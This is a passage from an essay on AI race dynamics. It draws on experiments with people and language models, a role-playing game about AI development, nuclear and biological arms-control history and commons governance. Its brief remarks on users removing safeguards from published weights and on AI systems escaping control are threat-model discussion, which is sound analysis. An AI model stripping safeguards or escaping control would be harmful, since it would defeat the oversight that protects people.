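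This works only while the developer runs the model as a service. If someone published the weights, users could remove the safeguards, and *p* would return to one in a million. A rule that covers only closed models has a similar gap. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework reviews certain closed models for cyber risk but so far doesn't cover open-source ones.

Tiers also give power to whoever decides who belongs in each. A company might exclude its competitors and critics, and a government might exclude its opponents. Countries left in the lower tier may also object, just as countries have objected to nuclear rules that allow some states to have weapons and forbid them to others. An independent body could set the conditions for each tier and hear appeals, but its members would need protection from the companies and governments whose decisions they reviewed.

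It also matters whether a restriction ends by default. If it continues until somebody lifts it, those who benefit from it can keep it in place just by delaying. If it expires after, say, six months unless the independent body renews it, they have to show that the danger remains. An expiry date would suit a danger that defenders can reduce in that time, such as a weakness in software. For a capability that lets one person start a pandemic, the same deadline could come long before any defence was ready, so the body should be able to keep the restriction until one exists.

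## Experiments with people, language models and role-play

Most of the models so far assume that players choose whatever brings them the highest expected payoff. Experimenters have tested this by paying people to play the same games, and they find that behaviour also depends on things a payoff table leaves out, including what the game is called.

### A race for two pounds

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* put pairs of strangers into a race adapted from Han and colleagues' evolutionary model. The researchers recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and 340 finished. Most of the others ran out of time, and 27 failed a test on the rules.

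Each player ran a company and chose in every round between safe development, which moved them forward by 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them by 1.5. Two safe players each earned 1 point per round, and two unsafe players each earned 2. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on it had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

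Only the winner then faced the risk of a setback, which would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. The risk grew with the share of rounds in which the winner had been unsafe. For a winner who had always been unsafe, it was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

From the second round on, players chose unsafe development 64.0% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, 55.8% when it was 60% and 56.4% when it was 90%. The researchers had predicted that players would choose unsafe development less often at 90% than at 60%, but this didn't happen, even though at 90% two players who are always safe can expect 59 points each, compared with 6.8 each for two who are always unsafe. Players' taste for risk, which the researchers measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, didn't predict their choices.

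The higher rate at 10% is weak evidence that people respond to risk at all. The researchers added that version later, after seeing the first results, and 69% of its players were South African, compared with 23% and 43% in the other two. Once the analysis allows for nationality and other traits, the difference is no longer significant. (One caption in the paper gives the difference the wrong way round, but the tables agree with the figures above.)

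The opponent's last move predicted players' choices better. After the opponent made an unsafe move, a player's odds of choosing unsafe were about 2.4 times as high, which would raise a 45% chance to 66%. Earlier experiments with the repeated prisoner's dilemma also found that many people copy their opponent. In this study, however, the researchers looked for the pattern only after their predictions had failed. In the analysis they had planned in advance, which allows for some pairs being less careful than others throughout, the effect was less than half as large as in the comparable later analysis and just missed statistical significance.

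The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker still. When both players had just played safe, each step of lead lowered a player's odds of choosing unsafe by about a quarter. This result is barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). When only the opponent had just played safe, a lead was associated with slightly more unsafe play. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because players get ahead by making unsafe moves.

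In this experiment, one player's setback did not affect the other's earnings, which makes losing more attractive than it would be in a real disaster. Suppose the maximum risk is 90% and the race lasts nine rounds. One player is always unsafe, and the other is safe in the first round and unsafe afterwards. The second player finishes half a step behind and keeps 16.6 points for certain. The winner has 118.4 points but can expect to keep only 11.8. If a setback wiped out both players' earnings, the runner-up could expect to keep only 1.7. In Tan's model and the others with a shared disaster, nobody can escape the danger by letting a rival win. The experiment is therefore poor evidence of how people behave when someone else's carelessness could ruin them.

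### A disaster that everyone shares

Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested whether groups of ten people could avoid a shared disaster in *Climate Negotiations Under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012). Each person could buy up to 20 chips for a common pool, the first ten at €0.10 each and the rest at €1 each. Every chip in the pool paid each member of the group €0.05. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. The players could propose a target and pledge contributions beforehand, but the pledges were not binding.

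A group can reach the threshold of 150 chips if each member spends €6 on 15 chips. Anyone who expects the others to do this has a strong reason to do the same, because buying one fewer €1 chip would cost that person €15. This makes the game a stag hunt. Most groups avoided the loss, including groups that knew the threshold but not the exact size of the loss.

In other groups, the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. Within that range, each extra chip lowered the chance of disaster by only one percentage point, which was worth €0.15 to the person buying it. Each chip also paid its buyer €0.05, so a €1 chip was worth €0.20 to its buyer and €2 to the group. Players therefore faced a prisoner's dilemma, and cooperation collapsed.

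In a follow-up, *Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty About Climate Tipping Points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg varied the width of the range. Groups often avoided disaster when the range was narrow, but almost never when it was wide. With the payoffs above, buying a €1 chip is in a player's own interest only if the range is narrower than about 16 chips.

The result is discouraging for AI, because nobody knows how capable a system has to be before it becomes dangerous. Developers could all agree that a disaster would be terrible and still go on, each thinking its own next step was unlikely to cause one. A treaty could set a precise limit on, say, the computing power used to train a model, but someone would have to punish violations, because crossing the limit might do no harm. In the experiment, the known threshold worked because missing it guaranteed a loss.

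### The same dilemma under two names

In *The Name of the Game* (2004), Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross had Stanford students play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They told some students it was called the Community Game and others it was called the Wall Street Game. The payoffs were the same under both names. In the first round, about two thirds of the students cooperated in the Community Game and about one third in the Wall Street Game.

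The researchers had also asked people who knew the students to pick out likely cooperators and defectors. Their picks didn't predict what the students did, and the people making the predictions greatly underestimated the effect of the name. A second experiment, with Israeli pilots and their instructors, had similar results.

Giving a game a friendly name seems to change what players expect of someone who is choosing at the same time, rather than make them more generous themselves. In *Social Framing Effects*, Tore Ellingsen, Magnus Johannesson and colleagues (2012) found that the name stopped mattering when the players moved one after the other, and also when only one of them had a choice to make. If the name had made people more generous, it should have worked in those cases too.

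The outcome of a stag hunt depends on what each player expects the other to do. In the earlier example with a 20% risk of disaster, a player should hold off only if it is at least 44% sure that its rival will. If players' confidence matched the rates of cooperation at Stanford, they would hold off in a game with the first name and build in a game with the second. Talk of an AI race could therefore help to cause one. The effect is probably smaller between governments, which know a great deal about each other, than between students who had little to go on except the game's name.

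The wording may also have affected the AI race experiment. Players read in the instructions that they were in a "technological race" and competing for "technological supremacy". Every version used these words, so the results can't show how often people would have chosen the faster option if the game had been described differently.

### Small stakes and anonymous players

A contest for world power has far higher stakes than a £2 prize, but people can also cooperate when the stakes are high. In *Split or Steal?*, Martijn van den Assem, Dennie van Dolder and Richard Thaler (2012) studied a British television show in which pairs of contestants played a variant of the prisoner's dilemma for an average of more than $20,000. They found that 53% of contestants chose to share the money. However, the contestants had talked to each other first and played in front of an audience, unlike the participants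 in the AI race experiment.

Companies and governments are groups, and groups are generally more competitive with each other than individuals are in games of this kind, according to a review of experiments by Tim Wildschut and colleagues, *Beyond the Group Mind* (2003). A study of individuals may therefore make rivals look more cooperative than they would be. Anonymity could make them look less cooperative, because players who will never meet have no reputation to lose and can't sign a contract.

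These biases make the 56% rate of unsafe choices an unreliable estimate for AI companies. Comparing two versions of a game is more useful. For example, the stakes were small in all of Barrett and Dannenberg's groups, so small stakes alone can't explain why cooperation failed when the threshold was uncertain. Governments might still respond differently to that uncertainty, since they can pay for research to reduce it.

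### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) repeated the AI race with language models in place of people. The seven models were GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano from OpenAI, three versions of Google's Gemini Flash, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Five of these are small or fast models rather than their makers' strongest. Each model played against copies of itself.

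Over the first five rounds, people made unsafe choices 56% of the time, while the rate for language models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Claude Sonnet 5 made unsafe choices 22% of the time and Claude Opus 5 33%. The table gives the rates for the other five models at each level of maximum risk, along with the evolutionary model's predictions.

| | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
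|---|---|---|---|
| **Evolutionary model** | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| **People** | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite** | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| **GPT-5.4-nano** | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| **GPT-5-nano** | 12% | 15% | 15% |

Neither people nor these five models made the sudden switch to safety that the evolutionary model predicts at 90%. Its predictions come close to people's behaviour only if its players are much worse at copying success and experiment more at random. Claude Opus 5 did switch, choosing the unsafe option in almost every decision at the lowest risk and in almost none at the highest. The figures for the language models are rough, since each comes from only ten races.

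People varied far more than any one model did. Pham and colleagues sorted the first five rounds of play into eleven common patterns, and people used all eleven. GPT-5-nano used three mostly safe patterns in 95% of cases, and Claude Opus 5 used only two. A single language model is therefore a poor substitute for a sample of people, even if its average is similar. GPT-5.4-nano's average of 54% was almost the same as people's, but its choices depended much less on its opponent's. In a statistical model trained to predict the next choice, the opponent's last move carried 48% of the weight for people and 7% for GPT-5.4-nano.

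The two OpenAI models also played races with three, four and five companies. GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither rate rose steadily with the number of companies, although Armstrong and colleagues' model would usually predict a rise. This isn't a fair test of that prediction, because adding companies also changed the payoffs in each round and lengthened the instructions.

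In these larger races, GPT-5-nano was unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading and 33% when it was last, which fits the idea that falling behind encourages risk. When the instructions described its company's executive as very willing to take risks, it was instead unsafe more often in the lead (63%) than in last place (50%), perhaps because the most reckless players got ahead.

Replacing the most cautious of six such descriptions with the most daring raised the rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. This sensitivity is a problem for other simulations too. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 simulated nuclear crises as the leaders of rival superpowers, and the scenario gave one side a risk-tolerant style of leadership. Moves in that role may reflect the description more than the model's judgement of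 the crisis.

It is also unclear how well language models understand these games. Pham and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that wasn't one of the seven. It was correct 97% of the time when recalling the rules, but only 22% when updating the state of the race and 17% when working out expected payoffs. In another test, they replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q and told the same game as several different stories. The story affected play only when P meant safe. Larger models may do better, but experimenters have to check this before treating their choices as strategy.

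### Role-played races between states and companies

Players of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the development of advanced AI, can steal a rival's model, negotiate a treaty or start a war, none of which is possible in the experiments above. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what happened in 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024.

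Four teams, usually of two or three people, play the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies. Each turn represents two years. In it, the teams choose policies and decide what AI research to do, and they can keep some of this secret. A facilitator works out the results, often with dice. A team that builds the most advanced kind of AI in the game must roll dice to find out whether that AI is safe.

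No team delayed deploying that AI because of immediate concerns about safety, even though the facilitator explicitly offered the choice in almost every game and many players already knew about the risks. Companies spent much of their time telling governments how important safety was, then neglected it themselves as the race got closer. Agreements to slow down or to develop the AI jointly were rare. When teams made one, the facilitator sometimes secretly asked each party whether it would comply, and usually at least one party with substantial research resources chose to cheat.

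In many games, the side in second place attacked to stop the leader from finishing its AI, as Fearon's account of the commitment problem would suggest. Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to believe that a good outcome often requires an agreement that guarantees each state's autonomy, whoever builds the AI first, but they couldn't say what would make the winner keep to it.

Some games did go well, and the best results followed years of trust-building within the game, treaties with strict verification, or a pause before anyone reached the most advanced AI. Players were sometimes willing to stop before they had such a system, but never afterwards. If real developers are similar, an agreement to pause would have to take effect before any of them had one.

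Gruetzemacher and colleagues also thought that nationalising the companies, especially alongside an international agreement, was the most effective way to coordinate development. This gives some support to putting fewer actors in control, but the game is a poor test of how those actors would use that control, because play ends at about the time the winner takes power. Players often rejected the idea that one company could become rich enough to control the future. They may have judged markets correctly, or people may find such a concentration of power hard to imagine.

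All these findings are the recollections of three facilitators, who also designed the game and co-wrote the paper. They had filled in reports for only 17 of the 43 games and had compared experiences over the years. In at least 25 games, most players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, which takes a strong interest in AI risk. These players may have different priorities from presidents and chief executives.

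The rules also produced some of the results. The designers had companies move ahead of governments unless the governments acted early, so it isn't surprising that governments usually reacted too late. They left out most other countries because teams without advanced AI research had little effect in early versions. A workshop also has to end, and players who can see the end coming have the same reason to cheat as players in the last round of a repeated game. They also don't have to live with the damage they cause in the game.

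The refusal to delay is harder to attribute to the rules, since players could always delay. It suggests that knowing about a danger, and even arguing publicly for caution, may not be enough to make someone give up a lead. But 43 games with similar players and the same few facilitators can't show how likely a real company or state is to do the same.

### Authorities that groups choose, and leaders with more power

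If rivals can't restrain themselves, they could appoint someone to punish careless behaviour. Delia Baldassarri and Guy Grossman tested a small-scale version of this in *Centralized Sanctioning and Legitimate Authority Promote Cooperation in Humans* (2011), with 1,543 Ugandan farmers from 50 communities. The farmers played a public goods game, in which everyone gains if all contribute but each person does better by keeping the money. In some groups, a single monitor could punish members who contributed too little. The researchers either chose the monitor at random or let the group elect one.

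Having a monitor increased contributions, as Hobbes would have expected. But farmers responded more to an elected monitor than to one chosen at random, although both had the same power to punish. The monitor's effect therefore depended partly on how the monitor was chosen. A body that limits AI development might likewise get cooperation more easily if the companies and countries it regulates helped choose it.

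The comparison is limited because the monitor could see what everyone had contributed, whereas verification is one of the hardest parts of an agreement on AI. No farmer could grow powerful enough to ignore a punishment, either. The experiment also measured whether people obeyed the monitor, while the main worry about a single holder is what it would do to people who have no choice but to obey.

Samuel Bendahan, Christian Zehnder and colleagues (2015) studied how power affects leaders' corruption in *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone*. They assigned some participants to be leaders, who decided how much money they and their followers would receive. A leader could choose a payout that was good for the group or one that earned the leader more but reduced the group's total. The researchers varied the leaders' power by changing the number of followers and the range of available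 payouts.

In the first study, with 478 participants, leaders were more likely to enrich themselves at the group's expense if they had more followers, and also if they had more freedom of choice. The second study followed 240 participants over time. Leaders who scored higher on a measure of honesty behaved better at first, but their honesty didn't protect them from the effect of power. Abuse was most common among leaders with both high power and high testosterone, but this result needs repeating because it depends on a combination of traits in a sample of this size.

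These leaders were playing for modest sums and had no colleagues, courts or newspapers to answer to. The head of an AI company or a government has far more to gain from abusing power, but usually has more people watching. The leaders' position most resembles that of a holder that has already escaped such checks, since the followers couldn't refuse a payout or replace their leader. The experiment gives a group choosing a holder a reason not to rely on a candidate's record of honesty, which comes from a time when the candidate had less power.

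## Historical cases of dangerous technology and shared resources

Governments have faced several of these choices with far higher stakes than any experiment, and their record is a rough test of the models. The first case is a race in which one side dropped out.

### A race after the rival stopped

A player in a stag hunt will stop building if its rival stops, while a player in a prisoner's dilemma will continue. The Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build an atomic bomb in the Second World War, is close to a test of this difference. Fear of a German bomb drove the project at first. In June 1942, the physicist Arthur Compton warned that if the Germans knew as much as the Americans, they could be expected to drop atomic bombs in 1943.

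Germany decided at about that time that a bomb would take too much effort, but the Allies were slow to find out. British intelligence concluded by the end of 1943 that the German programme was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied that he couldn't treat this as final while any doubt remained. In November 1944, the head scientist of an Allied mission that searched captured German laboratories reached the same conclusion as the British. The project continued, even after Germany surrendered in May 1945. The United States tested its first bomb in July and dropped two on Japan in August. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, testified in 1954 that his staff had never worked harder to speed up the project than after the German surrender.

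In *Rotblat Account*, the physicist Joseph Rotblat explains that he left Los Alamos in December 1944 because the work had lost its purpose. He seems to have been the only scientist there to leave for this reason. Colleagues who shared his doubts told him they were staying because they wanted to see whether the theory was right, because the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, or because leaving would hurt their careers. He thought most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work. Few of the scientists knew what the planners intended. According to Arjun Makhijani, officials had discussed Germany as a first target and apparently rejected it as early as May 1943.

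The United States therefore behaved like a player in a prisoner's dilemma, but Germany wasn't the only other player. The war with Japan continued, and Rotblat recalls Groves remarking over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. The case shows that a project begun out of fear of one rival can acquire other reasons to continue, though not that racers never stop. It also shows that a developer can hurry without a competitor, whereas in Armstrong and colleagues' model a developer without one is patient. If China stopped developing advanced AI, American companies that now cite China as their reason for hurrying might still have other reasons to hurry.

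### Four years of monopoly

From August 1945 to August 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Given the commitment problem, one would expect the United States to offer to give them up later rather than at once, and the Soviet Union not to rely on the offer.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, an American plan of March 1946, tried to avoid this difficulty. It argued that inspecting national programmes would not be enough, and proposed a United Nations authority that would own all uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) explains that the authority would have spread its plants among several countries, so that no state would be far ahead if the scheme collapsed.

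The financier Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version to the United Nations that June. He kept one of the plan's best ideas: only the authority could lawfully do dangerous work, so any other plant doing it would be an unmistakable warning. But he added punishments that no country could veto. According to the text of his speech, in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), the United States would stop making bombs only after the controls were in "effective operation". Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order.

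| | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|
| **First step** | A survey of uranium and thorium, including Soviet deposits | A ban on atomic weapons |
| **American bombs** | Disposal once the controls work | Destruction within three months |
| **Violations** | Swift international punishment | Punishment under each state's own laws |
| **Security Council veto** | None on atomic matters | Stays in force |

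Each plan required the other side to take the first big risk. Zaidi and Dafoe call the order of steps in Baruch's plan a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could have learned where the Soviet uranium was and then abandoned the process, having given up very little. Henry Wallace, the US Secretary of Commerce, made the same complaint at the time. He wrote that the Soviet Union had only two cards, that the Americans did not know the state of its research and did not know what uranium and thorium it had, and that Washington wanted to see both cards before deciding whether to keep playing.

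Smaller steps can sometimes solve this problem. If two sides must each hand over something worth 10, and they take turns handing over a tenth, neither ever has more than 1 at risk. But a secret is hard to divide, and nobody can take it back once it is shared. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any inspections could have been informative enough for the Americans without seeming to Soviet leaders like a threat to their country's existence.

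It is also doubtful that either government wanted an agreement. Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on his files. In November 1946, he approved a call for permanent international inspection after a scientific adviser warned that the Soviet position looked weak without one, but this did not slow his programme. Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb, and that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons". In December 1946, ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for Baruch's proposals. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the Soviet veto in the Security Council kept the plan from going further.

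The failure of the talks fits the commitment problem, but Zaidi and Dafoe believe they would have failed for several other reasons too, including quarrels over Europe and American confidence in staying ahead. We therefore can't tell from this case how much the order of the steps mattered.

The United States did not use its nuclear monopoly to stop its rivals from arming, as a single holder is supposed to be able to do. Nor did it attack before losing its advantage, as the theory of preventive war suggests a state may. The monopoly was not a decisive advantage, because the United States had fewer than 20 bombs in 1947, too few to be sure of defeating the Soviet Union. Many officials also expected the monopoly to last, which gave them no reason to fight to preserve it. Two senior science advisers had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, but Groves thought Soviet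 industry far too backward, and the Soviet test of August 1949 surprised most American planners. By 1959, there were more than 10,000 nuclear weapons in the world.

### Unequal access by treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, allows five states to have nuclear weapons and forbids them to every other member. This unequal arrangement has lasted even though the excluded states could be safer with weapons of their own. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Israel, India and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

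The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty contains two different games, which may explain why it has lasted. The states without weapons are often in a stag hunt. Most of them would rather not pay for a bomb if their neighbours don't build one, and inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency give them some assurance that their neighbours aren't building one. The states with weapons and those without face a commitment problem, because those without gave up the bomb at once in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

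The treaty has done much better at the first game than at the second. *No Consensus, Again* (Bandarra, 2026) credits it with a central role in preventing proliferation but finds disarmament far harder to achieve. The nuclear powers did cut their stockpiles, from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to 12,241 in January 2025 (Geo.tv, *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations*, 2026). But the United States and Russia, which own 90% of the total, made most of these cuts under separate agreements with each other, and the last treaty limiting their arsenals expired in February 2026.

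In May 2026, the NPT's members failed for the third time in a row to agree on a review of the treaty. The immediate dispute was over Iran, which had not let inspectors into the nuclear sites that the United States bombed in June 2025, according to AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026). Diplomats cited in Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* said Washington insisted that the final document criticise Iran, while Iran wanted the document to condemn the attacks. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five recognised nuclear powers for refusing to discuss disarmament seriously.

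The Non-Proliferation Treaty helped keep the number of nuclear states low, but so did American protection of countries such as Germany and Japan. South Africa dismantled its six bombs before joining the treaty in 1991. Ukraine handed over the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s, though it had never had full control of them, and in return Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. A state that is asked to stay out of AI development in return for a share of the benefits could reasonably want some of those benefits in advance.

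### A treaty that nobody could check

The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975 with no inspection system. If the parties were in a prisoner's dilemma, one would expect them to cheat. If they were in a stag hunt, they might comply, but only as long as they trusted one another.

The Soviet Union helped draft the convention, then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in institutes that also did civilian research. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. A senior scientist defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992, 17 years after the convention came into force. By comparison, in one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, an agreement between two firms breaks down if progress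 stays hidden for more than 2.2 years.

The United States had already given up its biological weapons in 1969, without waiting for a treaty. It had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and officials saw little military use for germs that poorer countries could copy cheaply. Restraint was apparently the better choice for the United States whatever the Soviet Union did. The Soviet motive is less clear. Some scientists in the Soviet programme later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too. Inspections might have reassured Soviet leaders if they believed this, but would have needed penalties behind them if the leaders simply wanted the weapons.

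This case may be a closer match for AI than the nuclear ones, because a vaccine plant can hide a weapons programme just as an ordinary data centre can hide a training run that breaks an agreement. The Sverdlovsk accident also shows that a weapons programme can kill the people it is supposed to protect, and that secrecy stops them from learning why.

### Villages that governed their own commons

In these cases, states couldn't rely on one another and had no ruler above them. Hardin thought users of a shared pasture would be in the same position unless somebody coerced them. Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2009, collected evidence that users often make and enforce rules themselves. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she described fisheries, forests, irrigation systems and pastures that had lasted for generations without private ownership or central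 government control.

One of her cases is Törbel, a Swiss village of about 600 people that the anthropologist Robert Netting had studied. Its families owned their fields and hay meadows but shared the summer pasture in the mountains. In 1483, the residents formed an association to manage the shared land, and a rule of 1517 allowed each citizen to send up only as many cows as he could feed over the winter. This tied the size of the herd to the village's hay supply, and neighbours could easily check compliance by counting cows. A local official fined anyone who sent too many and kept half of each fine. The cattle owners voted on the rules and elected the people who ran the pasture.

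The earlier pasture example, in which an extra cow left its owner 0.8 better off, shows why this could work. If the official catches nine offenders in ten, any fine above about 0.9 makes adding the cow a loss on average. If he catches only one in ten, the fine has to be above 8, which a poor family might be unable to pay. Cows were easy to see, so affordable fines were enough, and the official's share of the fines gave him a reason to look for offenders.

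Access to the pasture in Törbel was unequal. Families with more hay could graze more cows, and an outsider who bought land in the village got no grazing rights.

Ostrom found eight features that the lasting arrangements tended to share:

- Everyone knows where the resource ends and who may use it.
- The rules suit local conditions, and those who benefit more also contribute more.
- Most of the people who live under the rules can help to change them.
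- The monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
- Penalties start small and grow if someone offends again or does more serious damage.
- Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
- The government lets users organise themselves.
- In large systems, small groups run their own affairs within bigger ones.

She also studied failures, such as the fishery at Bodrum in Turkey, where larger boats and newcomers arrived faster than the fishers could agree on limits, and competition took most of their profits. In a later review of 91 studies, Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás (2010) found good support for her principles. These studies mostly concern local resources, though, and Ostrom and four colleagues warned in *Revisiting the Commons* (1999) that global ones would be harder to manage. One reason was that there is only one planet to experiment on, whereas villages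 can learn from each other's mistakes.

### Which of these conditions hold for AI?

Four conditions helped the villagers of Törbel, and they apply very differently to the companies developing the most advanced AI and to people who download open-weight models.

| | Törbel | Leading developers | Users of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Few users** | A few hundred villagers | A handful of companies | Anyone with suitable computers |
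| **Visible conduct** | Neighbours can count cows | Outsiders can see data centres but not what runs in them | Almost none |
| **Repeated dealings** | For generations | Yes, unless one company wins for good | Mostly strangers |
| **Limited harm from one breach** | One cow too many | Uncertain, and possibly none of the others survives it | Usually trivial, occasionally catastrophic |

Ostrom's evidence is therefore more relevant to an agreement among the leading developers than to controls on millions of users. Even the developers don't meet the fourth condition. Small first penalties make sense in a village because the pasture survives the first offence. If one secret training run could produce a system that nobody controls, or give its owner a decisive advantage, the other developers might never be able to impose a second penalty.

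An agreement could partly restore this condition by setting its limit well below the level of danger. Suppose developers believe that training runs become dangerous somewhere between 10 and 20 units of computing power. If they set the limit at 5, a company caught using 6 has done no damage, and a modest fine may be enough. If they set it at 10, the first offence could cause a disaster. The wider margin would delay more of the benefits, and better training methods would gradually shrink it, so the developers would have to keep lowering the limit.

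Another advantage in Törbel was that the families who made the rules were the ones who would suffer if the pasture failed. A club of AI companies could satisfy most of Ostrom's principles and still leave out nearly everyone an accident would harm.

### How far the nuclear analogy goes

In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) compares America's present lead in AI to its former monopoly on atomic weapons. He fears that China may act before the lead grows, most likely by taking control of the Taiwanese factories that make nearly all the most advanced chips. He proposes that the two countries create a non-proliferation regime for models as capable as Anthropic's Mythos, which found serious flaws in widely used software. He also wants companies to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public, so much of the burden would fall on ordinary users.

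Ferguson expects China to negotiate now because it is behind and vulnerable. But by his own account, the Soviet Union would not discuss limits until it had caught up, and in 1946 it responded to its vulnerability by building a bomb. It didn't attack the United States to end the monopoly. The precedent suggests that a country in second place will try to catch up, which would be better than a war over Taiwan but worse than a treaty. The timescale also differs, since Ferguson reports Anthropic's estimate that others will match Mythos within 6 to 18 months.

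The strongest objection to the analogy is that a bomb is a weapon and AI is a general-purpose technology. A country can have a modern economy without nuclear weapons, but it might fall behind in medicine, industry and science without advanced AI. The NPT could offer civilian reactors in return for giving up bombs, but in AI the civilian product and the dangerous one may be the same model. Uranium is also scarce and hard to process, while anyone who steals a model can copy it. Baruch thought a state that seized an atomic plant would need up to a year to make a bomb, which would give others some warning. A thief with enough computers could run a stolen model almost immediately.

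Zaidi and Dafoe list several of these differences. They add that private companies lead the development of AI, and that a state gains little from more nuclear weapons once it can retaliate after any attack, while there is no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being useful. Nearly all these differences make an agreement on AI harder, so the failure of 1946 is a better guide to AI than the partial success of the NPT.

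History also offers very few cases, and they aren't independent, since the Manhattan Project led to the monopoly and the monopoly to the arms race. Zaidi and Dafoe treat the episode as a single observation and recommend studying how people made decisions rather than relying on how it turned out. The absence of nuclear war is weak evidence that the risk was low. If the risk had been 1% a year since the Soviet test of 1949, the chance of reaching 2026 without a nuclear war would still have been about 46%. Selecting cases by their outcome can also mislead. Ostrom set out to explain institutions that had lasted, and secret weapons programmes are known only if someone discovers them.

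Agreement on AI is easier in one respect, because a nuclear arsenal mainly threatens other countries, while an AI system that escapes control could harm the country that built it even if that country had no rivals. In the essay's model of the AI race, this danger turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt and gives developers a reason for restraint that nuclear powers didn't have to the same degree. But it will restrain only people who believe in it. Baruch spoke after Hiroshima had shown what the bomb could do, whereas governments may have to decide about AI without a comparable demonstration.

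## How AI developers and governments have behaved

Several leading AI companies exist because their founders feared what another developer would do. In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, and that it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. The two men founded OpenAI with others that December, and the email became public years later through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and started Anthropic in 2021. Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018, started xAI in 2023.

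### Did each safer developer add a racer?

Google now competes with three companies that grew out of attempts to do better than an existing developer. Judged only by the number of competitors, their entry has made the race more dangerous. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, with µ = 1, enmity of 1 and every capability public, going from two teams to three raises the chance of disaster from 67% to 75%. A newcomer could offset this if its example led the teams to trust each other more, but enmity among all three would have to fall to about 0.75 just to bring the risk back to 67%.

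Anthropic argues in its defence that it changes how its rivals behave, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". For example, he asks people who join Anthropic because of a safety practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this mechanism but replies that Anthropic's progress also draws others into racing towards superintelligence. He adds that a company can set an example from second place, which Amodei accepts, though he thinks the example has less force. If they are right, Anthropic could keep much of the benefit from second place while speeding up the field less.

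There is some evidence that AI developers copy each other's precautions. After Anthropic agreed to admit outside evaluators in September 2026, Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, according to the news agency ANI. But admitting evaluators burdens a company much less than slowing down, so this doesn't show that rivals would copy a more burdensome precaution. It is also impossible to observe what OpenAI and Google would have done if Anthropic had never existed.

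Some insiders reject the whole defence. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left Anthropic in September before his stock options vested. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", Kim reports in *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way*. Giving up the options is good evidence that he believed the accusation, but not that it was correct.

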